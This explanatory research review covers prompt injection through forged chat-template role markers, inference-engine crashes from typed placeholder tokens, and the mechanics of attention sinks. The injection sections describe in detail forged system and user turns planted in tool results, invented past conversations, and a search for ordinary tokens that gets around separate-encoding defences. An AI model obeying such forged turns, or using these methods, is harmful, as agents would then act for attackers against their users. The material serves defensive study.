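A typed reserved token can also crash an inference engine before the model produces an answer. Models that accept images or video use placeholder tokens to mark where a file's data belongs, and the software normally adds these when a user attaches a file. Ding and colleagues found that typing a placeholder's characters in a text message could make several engines look for image data that did not exist. In the worst cases the whole engine stopped, cutting off everyone who shared it. The researchers also used an automated tool to look for ways to read or change other users' conversations. It found none, but it tested the engines only from the outside.

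The team reported the problem to developers in July and August 2025. By the time of the talk, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had fixed it, but the developers of SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama and Hugging Face's inference engine had not responded. MLX's developers did not consider it a vulnerability, and Meta classed it as an attack that affects only the person who sends the message.

The talk also listed vLLM as fixed, but that was premature or only partly true. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists versions from 0.6.1 to just before 0.20.0 as vulnerable, so operators who serve image models with vLLM need version 0.20.0 or later. OSV rates the severity as medium because an attacker can stop the service but cannot access data. Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* credits Ding and Xu with the discovery. OSV classifies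 the flaw as a failure to check an index, so the fix may have stopped the crash without changing how vLLM converts typed markers.

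## Why models obey forged role markers

An operator can keep reserved tokens out of untrusted text by encoding it separately, but the characters of a forged marker still reach the model as ordinary text. Separate encoding removes the cause of the model's obedience if the model is responding to the reserved token, but it helps much less if the model is responding to the marker's appearance or the tone of the passage.

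### Injections that copy the chat template

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measures how much forged role markers strengthen an ordinary injection. It tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The injections are indirect, meaning that the attacker controls only what the tools return. The plain version tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, then gives the attacker's instruction. The ChatInject version uses the same words but puts the first part in a forged system turn and the attacker's instruction in a forged user turn, using the markers from the target model's own template.

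The InjecAgent benchmark gives the model one poisoned tool result and checks whether it then calls the attacker's tool. The AgentDojo benchmark runs complete tasks with simulated banking, travel and workplace-chat tools, and checks whether the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Across six open-weight models, forged markers raised the average attack success rate from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo.

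| Model | InjecAgent, plain (%) | InjecAgent, forged markers (%) | AgentDojo, plain (%) | AgentDojo, forged markers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |

Forged role markers hardly changed the attack success rate against Grok-2 on InjecAgent. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because Grok-2's template has only a light separator and no strong role markers. On AgentDojo, however, the forged markers tripled the rate. With forged markers, gpt-oss-120b had the lowest rate on one benchmark and the second highest on the other, so neither benchmark alone is a good measure of how vulnerable a model is.

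Forged markers also let an attacker invent a past conversation. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote seven-turn dialogues in which an assistant gradually agrees to the attacker's request. These dialogues succeeded in about 8% of InjecAgent cases on average as plain text, and in 52% with forged markers around each turn.

An attacker may not know which model an agent uses, so each template was also tested on the other models. Most models were less vulnerable to another model's template than to their own. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 obeyed 57% of instructions that used its own markers and at most 0.3% of those that used another model's. Qwen3 was nearly as vulnerable to Kimi-K2's template (36%) as to its own (39%), and the two templates end a turn with the same marker.

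The templates of closed models are secret, so Chang and colleagues used markers from open-weight models by the same companies. On AgentDojo, the gpt-oss markers raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's markers raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. The markers of Google's Gemma 3 raised it against Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 8.2% to 10.3%. Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models' templates resemble those of the same company's open models. This resemblance can't fully explain the results, because the highest success rate against Grok-3 on InjecAgent, 50.9%, came with Gemma 3's markers.

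### Three possible causes

A forged turn could influence a model in three ways. Its markers may be encoded as reserved tokens, whose vectors the model learned to interpret during training. Even if the markers are split into ordinary subwords, the model could still recognise their text as a tag. The style of the passage between the markers may also resemble a user giving an order more than a web page.

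ChatInject's main comparison changes the tokens and the marker text together, so it cannot separate their effects. In a smaller test, the team replaced the markers' letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets. Success on AgentDojo fell from 51.4% to 0.3% for gpt-oss-120b and from 54.8% to 17.5% for Qwen3, the same as for plain injections. The drop might mean that the reserved token is essential, but look-alike characters also change the text. In another test, the team randomly altered a tenth of the template's characters, which should stop many markers from matching a reserved token. The attack still did better than a plain injection on all three models. The team used hosted services throughout and could not see which token ids the models received.

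### The same text with different tokens

Zhan and colleagues separated the two by keeping the text fixed and changing only the tokens. They ran open-weight models themselves and supplied the token ids directly. Their forged block closes the tool turn, opens a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and reopens a user turn. For each InjecAgent case they built four versions of the prompt:

- **Reserved:** each forged marker is one reserved token, as under default settings.
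- **Split:** each forged marker is a series of ordinary subwords.
- **Matched:** the markers are reserved tokens, but ordinary words near the start of the tool result are in unusually small pieces, so that the prompt has as many tokens as Split.
- **Plaintext:** the injection has role labels in plain words and no markers.

Reserved, Split and Matched contain exactly the same characters. Matched is necessary because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and a different division of the same text can itself change a model's behaviour. The researchers define the identity gap as

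Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

where ASR is the attack success rate. Since Matched and Split have the same text and the same number of tokens, Δ measures how much the reserved tokens add.

Take Llama-3.1-8B on the 400 "direct harm" cases, in which the attacker wants the agent to call a harmful tool. The attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases with Reserved and 97.8% with Matched, so the extra tokens made almost no difference. With Split it succeeded in 39.7%. The identity gap is 58.2 points, or about 233 of the 400 cases. (Subtracting the rounded rates gives 58.1.) Plaintext succeeded in 51.6%, so markers in ordinary subwords were worse for the attacker than no markers at all. The advantage of Reserved over Plaintext therefore has three parts:

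98.2 − 51.6 = 46.6 = 0.3 (fewer tokens) + 58.2 (reserved tokens) − 11.9 (marker text)

For Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives 64.4 = 1.4 + 8.1 + 54.9. The text of the markers accounts for most of the total, and the reserved tokens add little.

| Model | Attack | Plaintext (%) | Split (%) | Matched (%) | Reserved (%) | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
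| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

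In three of the four model families, the gap is 39 to 66 points. It is statistically significant in every repeated run for every row except Qwen3-8B's data-stealing cases.

Changing the marker text confirms that Qwen3-8B behaves differently from the other models. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker, which keeps its length and number of tokens, lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on Qwen3-8B but changed it by less than 10 points on the other models. On Llama-3.1, the success rate fell as the text more closely resembled a real marker, from 52% with plain labels to 46% with an invented marker of the same shape and 40% with the real marker split into subwords.

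The large gaps persisted with new samples of cases, with a second inference engine, and with Matched's extra tokens placed right next to the markers, although Llama-3.1's direct-harm gap shrank to 44 points in one arrangement of those tokens. Qwen3-8B's result depends more on the attack. Two other forged blocks produced gaps of about zero and 19 points on it, compared with 55 and 62 on Llama-3.1. Changing the forged role from system to user moved the gap by less than 3 points on both models, which suggests that the boundary between turns affects them more than the forged role does. The same change, however, shrank GLM-4.5's gap by 25 points.

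Zhan and colleagues note that GLM-4.5's Reserved rate on direct harm, 71.5%, matches the rate in the earlier ChatInject study, whereas its Split rate is only 11.1%. The hosted service used in ChatInject therefore probably passed GLM-4.5's typed markers to the model as reserved tokens.

On AgentDojo, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B. Fewer attacks succeed on this benchmark, so the success rate has less room to fall. For Llama-3.1 on banking tasks, it fell from 19.1% with Matched to 6.7% with Split. This drop of about two-thirds is proportionally slightly larger than the one on InjecAgent.

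### Why the reserved token matters

A reserved token affects the model through the vector that its id selects. To test whether this vector is enough, Zhan and colleagues kept the tokens of the Reserved prompt and replaced only the vectors at the forged markers. They tried the average of the marker's subword vectors, the vector of the most similar ordinary token, and the vector of a different reserved token.

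| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2 | 84.1 |
| Average of its subwords | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| Nearest ordinary token | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| Another reserved token | 96.1 | 86.9 |
| None (Split, for comparison) | 39.8 | 78.2 |

On Llama-3.1, a single ordinary vector of the right kind fully restored the attack, but the average of the subwords did not. The Qwen3-8B result is less informative because Split was only six points below Reserved in this experiment.

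Training on conversations seems to create much of this effect. Zhan and colleagues compared three chat models with the base models they came from. Base models do not end their turns, so the researchers could not count tool calls and compared logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. For each prompt, they subtracted the logit of the user's tool from that of the attacker's tool, and measured how much higher the result was with Matched than with Split. From base model to chat model, this difference rose from 0.15 to 7.82 for Qwen3-1.7B, from −0.46 to 0.68 for Qwen3-8B, and from −2.60 to 0.33 for Seed-OSS-36B. None of the base models clearly favoured the reserved marker.

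Split also depends on the model's reasoning. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers turned this off, success with Split fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the versions with reserved tokens did slightly better. The gap between them grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. On Qwen3-32B, it grew from 17.6 to 34.7 points. Qwen3 apparently needs to reason to work out that a split marker begins a new turn, but responds to a reserved marker without reasoning. Reasoning therefore made the split markers more effective, although a developer might expect it to help a model notice an attack.

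Zhan and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way learns to treat the markers' vectors as a sign that a new turn with instructions has begun. The results are consistent with this, but the vectors may signal something broader than the start of a turn. The reserved tokens used as replacements in the swap experiment normally mark the end of a text in Qwen3 and a built-in tool call in Llama-3.1. These tokens don't open a turn, but they worked about as well as the real markers.

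If an ordinary token can have nearly the same effect as a reserved one, an attacker can search for it. Zhan and colleagues tested this attack against separate encoding. For each model, they tried more than 100 replacements for the markers on practice cases, then tested the best one on new cases.

| Model | No defence (%) | Defence, six simple respellings (%) | Defence, full search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
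| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |

The full search restored most of the attack's effectiveness that the defence had removed. On every model except Qwen3-8B, the best replacement was an ordinary token whose embedding vector was close to that of the reserved token. A filter that looks for text resembling a marker could miss such a token. Finding it with this search requires many trial runs and the model's embedding vectors, which anyone can download for an open-weight model. Separate encoding is still worthwhile because it adds almost no overhead and stops attackers who copy the published template, though it doesn't stop one who prepares an attack for a particular model.

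### An earlier study that found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion seven months earlier in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*. They built a program that searches for effective forged templates, and the templates it found had an average success rate of about 80% on AgentDojo. To find out why the templates worked, they took cases in which Qwen3-8B obeyed the forged template but not a plain injection, altered the markers, and measured the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call.

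Splitting each marker into single characters lowered this probability only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Replacing the angle brackets with HTML codes lowered it to 46.29%, and removing the brackets lowered it to 0.05%. Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax rather than on particular special tokens.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the missing effect to a ceiling in the measurement. When a probability is close to 100%, even a large change in the underlying scores (logits) barely changes it. For example, if the attacker's tool has only one rival and leads it by 10 logits, softmax gives the tool a probability of 99.995%. If splitting the markers cuts the lead to 6, the probability is still 99.75%.

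To check this, Zhan and colleagues applied the same kind of measurement to 209 of their own Qwen3-8B cases, selected in the same way. Splitting the markers into characters lowered the average probability from 99.998% to 99.860%, and the probability had been above 99% in every case before the split. On Llama-3.1, the average fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. When Qwen3-8B instead wrote its whole reply, the split reduced attack success by 54 points. One likely reason for the difference is that the measurement supplies the start of a tool call, so the model only has to choose which tool comes next. In a real run, it also has to decide whether to call a tool.

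This is strong evidence that Deng and colleagues' measurement could have hidden a large effect, although Zhan and colleagues used their own cases and a simpler forged template. But the missing reserved tokens don't account for all 54 points, since splitting the markers into the tokenizer's usual subwords reduces the attack's success by only about 8 points on this model. Splitting them into single characters reduces it more, probably because this also makes the marker's text harder for the model to recognise.

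Deng and colleagues were therefore partly right about Qwen3-8B, where the text of the marker matters most. But they were wrong to generalise from it, because reserved tokens matter less on Qwen3-8B than on the other three models in Zhan and colleagues' main experiment.

### Measuring which role a model perceives

Ye and colleagues studied the third possible cause, the style of the passage, by examining the model's internal vectors. Their tool is the role probe, a small classifier that estimates from a token's vector which role the model assigns to it. They trained probes for each model as follows:

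1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text with no connection to chat.
2. They put a copy of each passage between the markers of each role: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This gave about 1,250 sequences.
3. They ran the sequences through the model and collected the vector of every content token, leaving out the markers themselves.
4. They trained the probe to predict the role from the vector.

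For a token with vector h, the probe computes

P(role | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where W and b are the numbers it learns. Because every role has the same passages, the probe can learn only how the surrounding markers change the vectors. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness", and that of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought".

The first test of the probes used a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%. With all the markers removed, it was still 83%. With the whole conversation inside a single user message, it was 85%, and the reasoning's Userness was only 2%. Although the probes had learned to detect markers, they responded to text that only sounded like reasoning.

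The researchers then imitated an injection by placing text written by users between tool markers, where its Userness should be close to zero. They did this using 200 conversations and four models.

| Model | Userness with user markers (%) | Userness with tool markers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 |

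Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for this tendency of the model to represent text as belonging to the role it sounds like, even when the markers assign it to another. Position can have a similar effect. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe rated unmarked text near the start of a sequence as resembling a system message, but gave a real system message that began at the hundredth token a score of only 5%.

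To test whether role confusion predicts obedience, the researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise web pages containing a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. They wrote 212 different frames for the same command. Some stated in plain words that the text came from the user or a tool, others imitated chat markers, and some had no role signal. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success after the researchers accounted for the role each frame claimed. In their statistical model, a ten-point rise in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

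Researchers found that forged reasoning in a model's usual style led several models to accept harmful requests, while the same argument in ordinary prose was far less effective.

The probes show that a model's vectors contain information about roles, but not that the model uses it to decide what to obey. The prediction test makes such use more likely, but a frame that raises Userness might also make the command more persuasive in some other way. Researchers could settle the matter by changing the vectors along the probe's direction, leaving the text alone, and checking whether obedience changes. The prediction test also used only one model and one command.

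### Whether the two accounts conflict

Ye and colleagues write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal vectors. This is hard to reconcile with the identity gap. Turning role markers into ordinary text reduced attack success on Llama-3.1 from 98% to 40%, which could not have happened if the markers had no effect on how the model treats a passage.

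But the two teams changed different things. Zhan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed the tokens of the forged markers, so their gap measures what reserved tokens add to the same wording. Ye and colleagues changed which genuine markers surrounded a text, or how a command was framed, and never compared reserved and split versions of the same marker. They also didn't measure at the marker positions, where the vector swaps had their effect. In the agent test, most frames were plain statements or imitated other models' markers, but at least one of the five frames with the highest Userness used gpt-oss's own markers, so reserved tokens may have contributed to some of the successes.

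The probe results show that markers have some effect, since the probes could not work unless markers changed the vectors of neutral text. Tool markers also lowered the Userness of user-style text by 3 to 12 points. Markers may therefore matter most when a passage's style gives little indication of its source. They can also reinforce the style, as when a forged turn boundary precedes an order that already sounds like a user's.

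Qwen3 is the only model family in both studies, and the findings are compatible in that both Qwen3 models infer the role from how the text looks. Qwen3-8B relies mainly on the marker's text, and Qwen3-30B-A3B relies more on the passage's style than on the markers around it. The agreement is loose because a marker's spelling and a passage's style are different things, and the two models differ in size and design.

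The gpt-oss models are harder for Ye and colleagues to explain. In ChatInject's AgentDojo tests, gpt-oss-120b obeyed 51.4% of injections that used its own markers, 0.3% of those that used look-alike characters, and at most 10.8% of those that used any other model's template. The attacker's instruction was the same each time, so its style cannot explain the difference. This model's behaviour depends heavily on the exact marker, whatever the probes detect in it.

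The best explanation for all these results is that models infer roles from several cues, and that different models weight them differently. Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B depend heavily on the reserved vector, while Qwen3-8B can usually work out the role from the marker's text if it has room to reason. Style and explicit claims about the source also matter in at least some models. Markers are not always necessary, since Llama-3.1 obeyed about half of the Plaintext injections, though GLM-4.5 obeyed almost none of the direct-harm ones. A defence that removes one cue will therefore help some models much more than others.

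Researchers could test this explanation by applying role probes to the Reserved, Matched and Split prompts, writing each injected instruction once like a user's message and once like a document. If splitting the markers lowers both Userness and obedience, the reserved vector probably works by changing how the model represents the instruction's role. If obedience falls but Userness does not, the marker must affect the model's actions in a way the probes don't detect.

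## Why attention collects on the first token and on delimiters

An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention from other positions although it carries little information about the subject. The first token of the input is usually the strongest sink in a chat model, but full stops, line breaks and separators can also be sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

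A heavily attended token would be a convenient place to store information for later, so attention sinks are an obvious place to look for hidden computation. In a causal model, a delimiter later in the prompt can hold information about the text before it, but the first token can't hold any about the rest of the prompt because it attends only to itself.

### A head with nothing to add

Some attention heads perform a narrow function. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, one head connects direct objects with their verbs. For most other words, this head has no relevant token to attend to, but its attention weights must still sum to one, so it adds some mixture of value vectors to the residual stream. The addition stays small if most of the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

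Suppose a head can attend to a start token and two words, with these scores and two-number value vectors:

| Token | Score | e to the score | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 6 | 403.4 | 0.991 | (0.1, 0) |
| First word | 1 | 2.7 | 0.007 | (4, 1) |
| Second word | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 | (−2, 3) |

The head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors, about (0.12, 0.01). Without the start token, the same two scores give the words weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the output becomes (2.39, 1.54). That vector is 23 times as long and consists of information unrelated to the head's job.

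Real sinks do have short value vectors, though not as short as in this example. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 sink tokens with 10,000 ordinary ones in LLaDA, a model that fills in many words in parallel. The value vectors averaged 2.36 in length at the sinks and 7.60 at the ordinary tokens. A map of attention weights therefore overstates how much a sink contributes. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that BERT's special tokens also seem less important once researchers account for vector length.

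### BERT's separator token

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined BERT's 144 attention heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each passage had two paragraphs, each followed by a separator token. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators together received more than half of the attention. They would have received 1/64 if the heads had spread their attention evenly over 128 tokens.

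The team considered whether the separator might collect a summary of its paragraph for other heads to read. If it did, heads processing the separator would have to attend broadly over the paragraph, but they put more than 90% of their attention on that separator and the other one.

Other evidence suggested that attention to the separator is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. In the head that links objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. The team also calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's predictions. Attention to the separator becomes high from layer 5 onward, but changing it there has very little effect on the predictions.

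This is good evidence that the separator isn't a general store of paragraph summaries, but it doesn't rule out that a few heads use it that way. The calculation also covers only small changes, and removing a sink altogether has a very different effect.

### Long texts and the first four tokens

A model's key-value cache grows with the conversation, so engineers want to discard old entries. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tested doing so with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

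| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The opening words of a book have little bearing on a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later, and line breaks have even less. The model needed something at the start of the sequence, but its meaning hardly mattered. As the softmax example shows, losing the sink is so damaging because removing its large exponential from the denominator shifts its weight to tokens that should have received almost none, and this happens in most heads at once.

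Xiao and colleagues used this finding in a method called StreamingLLM, which keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones. Several models ran stably with it over four million tokens, and it was up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing the window for each new token. The method discards the text in between, so it doesn't give a model a longer memory.

One initial token was enough for three of the four models the team compared, but Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 11.88 with one and 9.59 with four. Xiao and colleagues think that a model comes to rely on several initial tokens when its training texts have no consistent first token. Llama-2's makers put a start token before each paragraph, but they then cut the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token. The team tested the explanation by training models with 160 million parameters. A model trained with the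 same learned token at the start of every sample needed only that initial token in the cache to reach a perplexity of 18.01. An ordinary model needed at least two initial tokens to come close.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few numbers in the residual stream that grow to thousands of times the typical size. They always occupy the same few dimensions of the vector and mostly appear at the first token and at delimiters. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), summarising that work, says they also appear at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". Once these numbers appear, attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that carry them. Those tokens contribute nearly the same value vector at every position, so they act as a bias, a constant that the model adds regardless of the input.

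Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how this happens in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself. Each early attention block therefore applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt, which turns its vector towards a particular direction.
2. In one or two early layers, the small network that follows attention strongly amplifies vectors pointing in this direction. Its output grows with the square of the alignment, and a few channels (places in the vector) jump together.
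3. Layers add to the residual stream, so the large numbers persist until one or a few layers near the end add matching numbers of the opposite sign.
4. Before each attention block, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. The huge numbers account for nearly all of the first token's length, so the rescaling shrinks everything else to almost nothing.
5. The resulting key is nearly the same in every prompt. In many heads, ordinary queries match it better than they match the keys of other tokens.

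The rescaling in step 4 is

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

where d is the number of entries in the vector h and ‖h‖ is its length. Take a vector of 4,096 entries, each about 1 in size. Its length is 64, and rescaling leaves the entries at about 1. If one entry is 3,818, the largest activation in a model that Sun and colleagues trained, the length becomes about 3,818. After rescaling, the large entry is 64 and the others are only about 0.017.

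Whether a token produces massive activations depends far more on its position than on its identity. When the researchers placed each token of a model's vocabulary first in the input, between 98.4% and 99.9% of them produced massive activations, depending on the model. The same tokens rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks are exceptions because early attention heads at these tokens put most of their attention on the token itself, regardless of what came before. The delimiter then goes through nearly the same transformation as a first token. In the related study *What Layers When*, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) trained models to skip unneeded computation and found that early layers did more computation on the start token and on punctuation.

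Massive activations often lead to attention sinks, but sinks can also form without them. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which weakening the training signal through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but did not remove the sinks. When Sun and colleagues added a second rescaling step after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sinks barely changed.

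### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, which allows a direct test of what the attention sink depends on. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) changed one component at a time in the smallest GPT-2 model and measured how much attention the first position received from tokens in the second half of a 40-token text.

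| Change | Attention to the first position (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3 |
| Remove the first token's own embedding | 56.1 |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 1.7 |
| Remove the constant that GPT-2 adds to every query | 25.1 |
| Disable three key channels that carry massive activations | 36.7 |
| Disable three random key channels | 56.3 |

In GPT-2, the first layer's MLP amplifies a signal that marks the first position, and the attention sink depends on this signal. Every query has a constant component that matches it, so tokens attend to the first position regardless of their own content, and the identity of the first token makes almost no difference.

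Many other models add no constant to their queries, and some have no position vectors, but they still develop sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different designs reach the same result through different circuits. This makes sinks unlikely to be an accident of one architecture and suggests that they do something useful during training.

### What sinks are for

In 2024, Xiangming Gu and colleagues studied when attention sinks emerge during training and attributed them to softmax, which forces attention weights to sum to one. Small models they trained without this constraint developed no sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* summarises their view that the sink acts as a bias in the keys, absorbing surplus attention without adding to the result.

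Federico Barbero and colleagues (2025) argue that attention to the start token benefits the whole network. Every layer mixes each position's vector with those of earlier positions, so over dozens of layers the vectors could become too similar, and a small change in one word could spread through all of them. Attention to a start token with a small value vector slows this mixing. Zhang and colleagues note that removing the start token from a model trained with it can severely harm performance, especially on long texts.

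The two accounts are compatible, because when many heads add nothing at a given position, there is less mixing between tokens overall. Barbero's team describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

Ran-Milo (2026) formalised this behaviour as a task in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*. A sequence contains a start token, several tokens with random content, and one trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero. Ran-Milo proves that, for a one-layer model and any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that if the model's worst-case error is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ it puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the start token at every later position except the trigger.

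The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a position without the trigger gives substantial weight to ordinary tokens. Its output must be about zero, so the value vectors of those tokens must be about zero too.
2. The content is random, so this must hold for a whole range of possible tokens, including some that differ clearly from each other.
3. The trigger position uses the same value vectors to calculate its average. If two different tokens both have a value vector of about zero, it can't tell them apart, and the average will be wrong for at least one of them.

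The weight can safely go only on the start token, because the average never depends on that token's content. Ran-Milo also shows that the task requires no sink if the model replaces softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and so lets every weight be zero at once. The behavior of small trained models matched the theorems.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. It also concerns near-perfect performance on one artificial task. A language model might perform well with a head that is only roughly silent, and an experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that some do. They trained 7-billion-parameter models and measured the share of heads with a strong sink at the first token. This sink ratio was 46.0% when the training objective covered positions 1 to 4,096, but 13.0% when it left out roughly the first thousand.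 Both models had a perplexity of 10.1.

Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words and ignore distant ones. The result fits less well with Barbero's account, under which longer contexts should need more protection against mixing. But the ratio counts only attention to the first token, so it could miss attention that moved to a different sink.

If sinks let heads stay inactive, removing the heads that use them most should do little harm. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested this by removing heads, starting with those that attend most to the start token. Removing an eighth of the heads from Gemma-3-4B lowered its average accuracy on multiple-choice tests from 64.8% to 64.1%. Removing a quarter from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 63.1% and raised perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55, so some of these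 heads must be useful on ordinary text. Like the apostrophe head, they may be inactive most of the time and active when their trigger appears.

Removing a silent head barely changes the residual stream, because the head's contribution was already close to zero. Removing the start token instead leaves the head in place, and the head then adds a large mixture of irrelevant vectors to the stream.

### Giving the model another outlet

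If sinks exist because attention weights must sum to one, a model with another way to silence a head should not need them. The simplest change, which the programmer Evan Miller proposed in 2023, adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

weight of token i = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

where x is a token's score. All the weights can now approach zero together. The extra term behaves like an invisible token with a score of zero and a value vector of zero. In the worked example, subtracting 6 from every score leaves the weights unchanged and gives the start token a score of 0, so its exponential is exactly 1. The start token was already doing the job of Miller's extra term, apart from its small value vector.

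OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a version in which each head learns the size of the extra term. The term has no value vector, so weight that goes to it adds nothing to the output. A head with a large term therefore outputs almost nothing unless some token scores highly.

Xiao and colleagues' experiments suggest that Miller's formula may not fully replace the first tokens. They trained one 160-million-parameter model with the formula from the start. Its perplexity was 29,214 when they dropped the first tokens from its cache, 19.90 when they kept one, and 18.01 when they kept four, so the model still relied on these tokens even though every head had the formula's extra term. This may be because a real token's value vector lets a head add a useful constant, whereas the extra term can add only zero. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* supports this idea with experiments in which massive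 activations did not form when attention had learned key and value vectors as explicit biases.

Gated attention gives each head an off switch after softmax. Zihan Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba introduced the version that Sun and colleagues later tested. The model calculates a number between zero and one from the vector at the current position, and multiplies the head's output by it. A head can then spread its attention in any way and still add nothing. Sun and colleagues trained models with several kinds of gate and compared them with other changes:

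| Change to the 7-billion-parameter model | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Gate for each channel, from the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
| Gate for each head, from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4 | 186 |
| One gate for all heads, from the current vector | 10.2 | 31.2 | 316 |
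| Gate for each channel, the same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2 | 1,922 |
| Gate from the token's embedding alone | 10.0 | 31.1 | 1,966 |

Only gates that responded to the context and could turn off individual heads or channels nearly eliminated attention sinks. Gates that were the same for every input, or that depended only on position, made little difference. This is the best evidence that sinks act as a switch. Perplexity hardly changed when the sinks disappeared, so good language modelling doesn't require them.

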